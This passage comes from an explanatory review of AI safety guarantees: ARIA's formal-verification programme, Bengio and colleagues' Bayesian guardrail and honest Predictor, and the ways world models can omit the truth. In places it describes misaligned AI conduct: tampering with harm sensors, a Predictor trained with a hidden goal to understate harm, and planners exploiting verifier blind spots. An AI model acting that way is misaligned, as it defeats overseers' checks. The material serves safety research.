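Ammann wants the theory to provide a common language for systems that mix software, physical dynamics, random disturbances and neural networks, without requiring a finite number of states or even of state variables. Specifications could include an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing.

When the programme began in 2024, it aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and AI has progressed faster than expected. ARIA therefore cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, moved its £18 million into tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first application.

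In cybersecurity, a proof can often cover every input to a program without estimating any probabilities. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a newly funded project to build verified software for running large language models. The properties to be verified include keeping different customers' queries separate when they share a processor. The paper also explains that AI is useful here even if nobody trusts it, because an AI system can search for a proof and a much simpler program can check the result.

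But a proof checker cannot verify that the world model is right. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, and funds research to help people audit them.

Ammann's plan sets goals for demonstrations by the end of 2027 but reports none completed. Its main evidence that verified components can withstand attack comes from HACMS, an earlier American military research programme that tested them on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. That result supports the plan's choice of cybersecurity, but it is not evidence that anyone can build an adequate ambiguity set for an AI system acting in society.

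*Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security research, and they disagreed most about verifiable and robust AI architectures. Among 12 respondents, the standard deviation of the ratings was about 1.6 points for importance and 1.7 for tractability, compared with about 0.7 on both measures for monitoring AI agents. The narrower goal of formally verifying security properties has clearer support. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks it ninth in importance on its research agenda and predicts that AI coding agents will reduce its cost.

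### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

An ambiguity set can also come from a Bayesian posterior. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. The guardrail starts with many theories of the world, discards the least plausible, and blocks the action if any remaining theory gives too high a probability of harm.

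To decide which theories remain, list them from most to least probable given the data. Keep a theory if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Call the resulting set 𝒯. If the true theory τ* had prior probability P(τ*), and α is less than δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1−δ

Pr(harm | τ*) ≤ max over theories τ in 𝒯 of Pr(harm | τ),

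for every action and at every time. The observations need not be independent, which makes this much more widely applicable than most of the control guarantees.

Like a barrier certificate, the proof uses a quantity that does not rise on average. If the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its posterior probability is such a quantity, so the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the true theory remains in 𝒯.

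An invented example shows how cautious the bound can be. Three theories had equal prior probabilities, and the data have changed them as follows:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.08 | 2% |
| C | 0.02 | 90% |

For δ = 0.05, α must be less than 0.0167. With α = 0.01, all three theories remain and the bound is 90%, so the guardrail blocks the action, even though the posterior-weighted average probability of harm is only about 2%. Raising α to 0.05 removes theory C and lowers the bound to 2%, but it also reduces the confidence to below 85%.

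With a million equally likely theories instead of three, α would have to be below one in 20 million. Data can still quickly eliminate a wrong theory if the theory's predictions about what the system observes differ from those of the true theory. But if the two differ only because the wrong theory predicts that an untested action is catastrophic, no amount of data will count against it without testing that action. Whether the guardrail blocks the action then depends on the prior, which has the same role as the Lipschitz constant in the box method.

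Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The payouts depended on ten unknown binary values, which gave 1,024 equally likely theories. The machine exploded if a payout exceeded a limit, so seeking high payouts conflicted with safety. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, but it rejected few when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

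Overall, the bound was valid more often than the theorem required, but this high success rate came from less dangerous actions. For actions that really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. For 95% confidence, the theorem would require α to be below 0.00005, which is in the very cautious range.

Keeping several theories helps when an AI system could tamper with the evidence. In one theory, "harm" means that harm has occurred, and in another it means that a sensor has recorded harm. Both fit the data equally well until the sensor fails. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set, so the guardrail can block tampering that the first theory counts as harmful.

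### An average instead of a maximum

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) rely on an average over theories. They propose training a "Predictor" to estimate the posterior probability of any statement, including that an action will cause harm. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the estimated odds of harm too far above the odds without an answer. In the example with three theories, a perfect Predictor would give a 2% probability of harm, while the cautious bound was 90%.

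Their theorem addresses the danger that training produces a Predictor with a hidden goal, which deliberately underestimates harm. They group the possible Predictors into bands with similar training errors and show that

Pr(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band under the random distribution from which training starts, and C limits how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The researchers argue that R is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its predictions.

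This guarantee holds relative to the posterior, not the true world. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues do not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data, and they leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. The theorem could therefore hold for a perfectly honest Predictor that fails to identify a danger. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining an honest Predictor with partly independent checks on the rest of the system.

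### When the set omits the truth

In an open world, nobody can list everything that might determine whether an AI system causes harm, so no useful ambiguity set is certain to contain the truth. This is the main objection to extending control guarantees to advanced AI. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a sceptical essay, compares the framework with the physical models that engineers use for buildings and bridges, and argues that hoping for very strong proofs from a formal safety specification goes far beyond that engineering practice.

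Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies. One is that other approaches also rest on assumptions, which are at least explicit in a world model, but this doesn't make a particular probability bound trustworthy. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only that one plan will work, while a verifier has to account for every harmful plan. An accurate model inside an AI system also doesn't help if engineers cannot extract and check it.

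Another reply is that a sound bound fails safely. If the ambiguity set is too large, the guaranteed probability of success is too low, and the gatekeeper refuses to deploy a useful system. This reply is correct if the set contains the truth and refusal is itself safe. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a power-grid controller cannot simply stop, so it needs a backup with its own guarantee.

Checking a system against every model in an ambiguity set does not guarantee safety if the set omits the true model. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators and, in every model in the set, each fails at most 1% of the time, independently of the other. The probability that both fail is then at most one in 10,000. In reality, they share a fuel line that freezes on one day in 200, so both fail at least 50 times as often as the bound allows, yet the gatekeeper approves the system. Doubling the permitted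 failure rate of each generator as a precaution raises the bound only to one in 2,500, because the failures are still independent in every model in the set.

Software proofs can fail in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware. For example, repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can change bits in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents can cover every possible input and still fail to rule out this attack.

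More data may not help a Bayesian guardrail that lacks the true theory. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million per step. One available theory puts it at one in a billion but describes the wind perfectly. The other has the right probability of catastrophe but overestimates the standard deviation of the wind by 1%. Because the wind affects every observation and the catastrophe almost none, the wind error lowers the second theory's log-likelihood about 17 times as much per step, on average, as the catastrophe error lowers the first's. After a million steps, even a guardrail with α at one in 100 million will almost certainly discard the second theory and underestimate the probability of catastrophe by a factor of 1,000.

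A capable planner can make such omissions more dangerous, because a search for plans that pass the verifier may find ones whose harmful effects every model leaves out. The worst-case calculation protects against plans that exploit model errors only when the set covers those errors. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem the related danger that an agent might learn to exploit mistakes in a neural network that estimates the risk.

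With monitoring, a system can fail safely despite some omissions from its world model. Ammann's plan includes software that checks whether new observations fit the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues want self-driving cars to switch to a backup when an assumption fails. This works if the mismatch appears early enough for the backup to act. A temperature sensor on the fuel line could warn the hospital before the generators fail, but only if someone foresaw the need and installed it.
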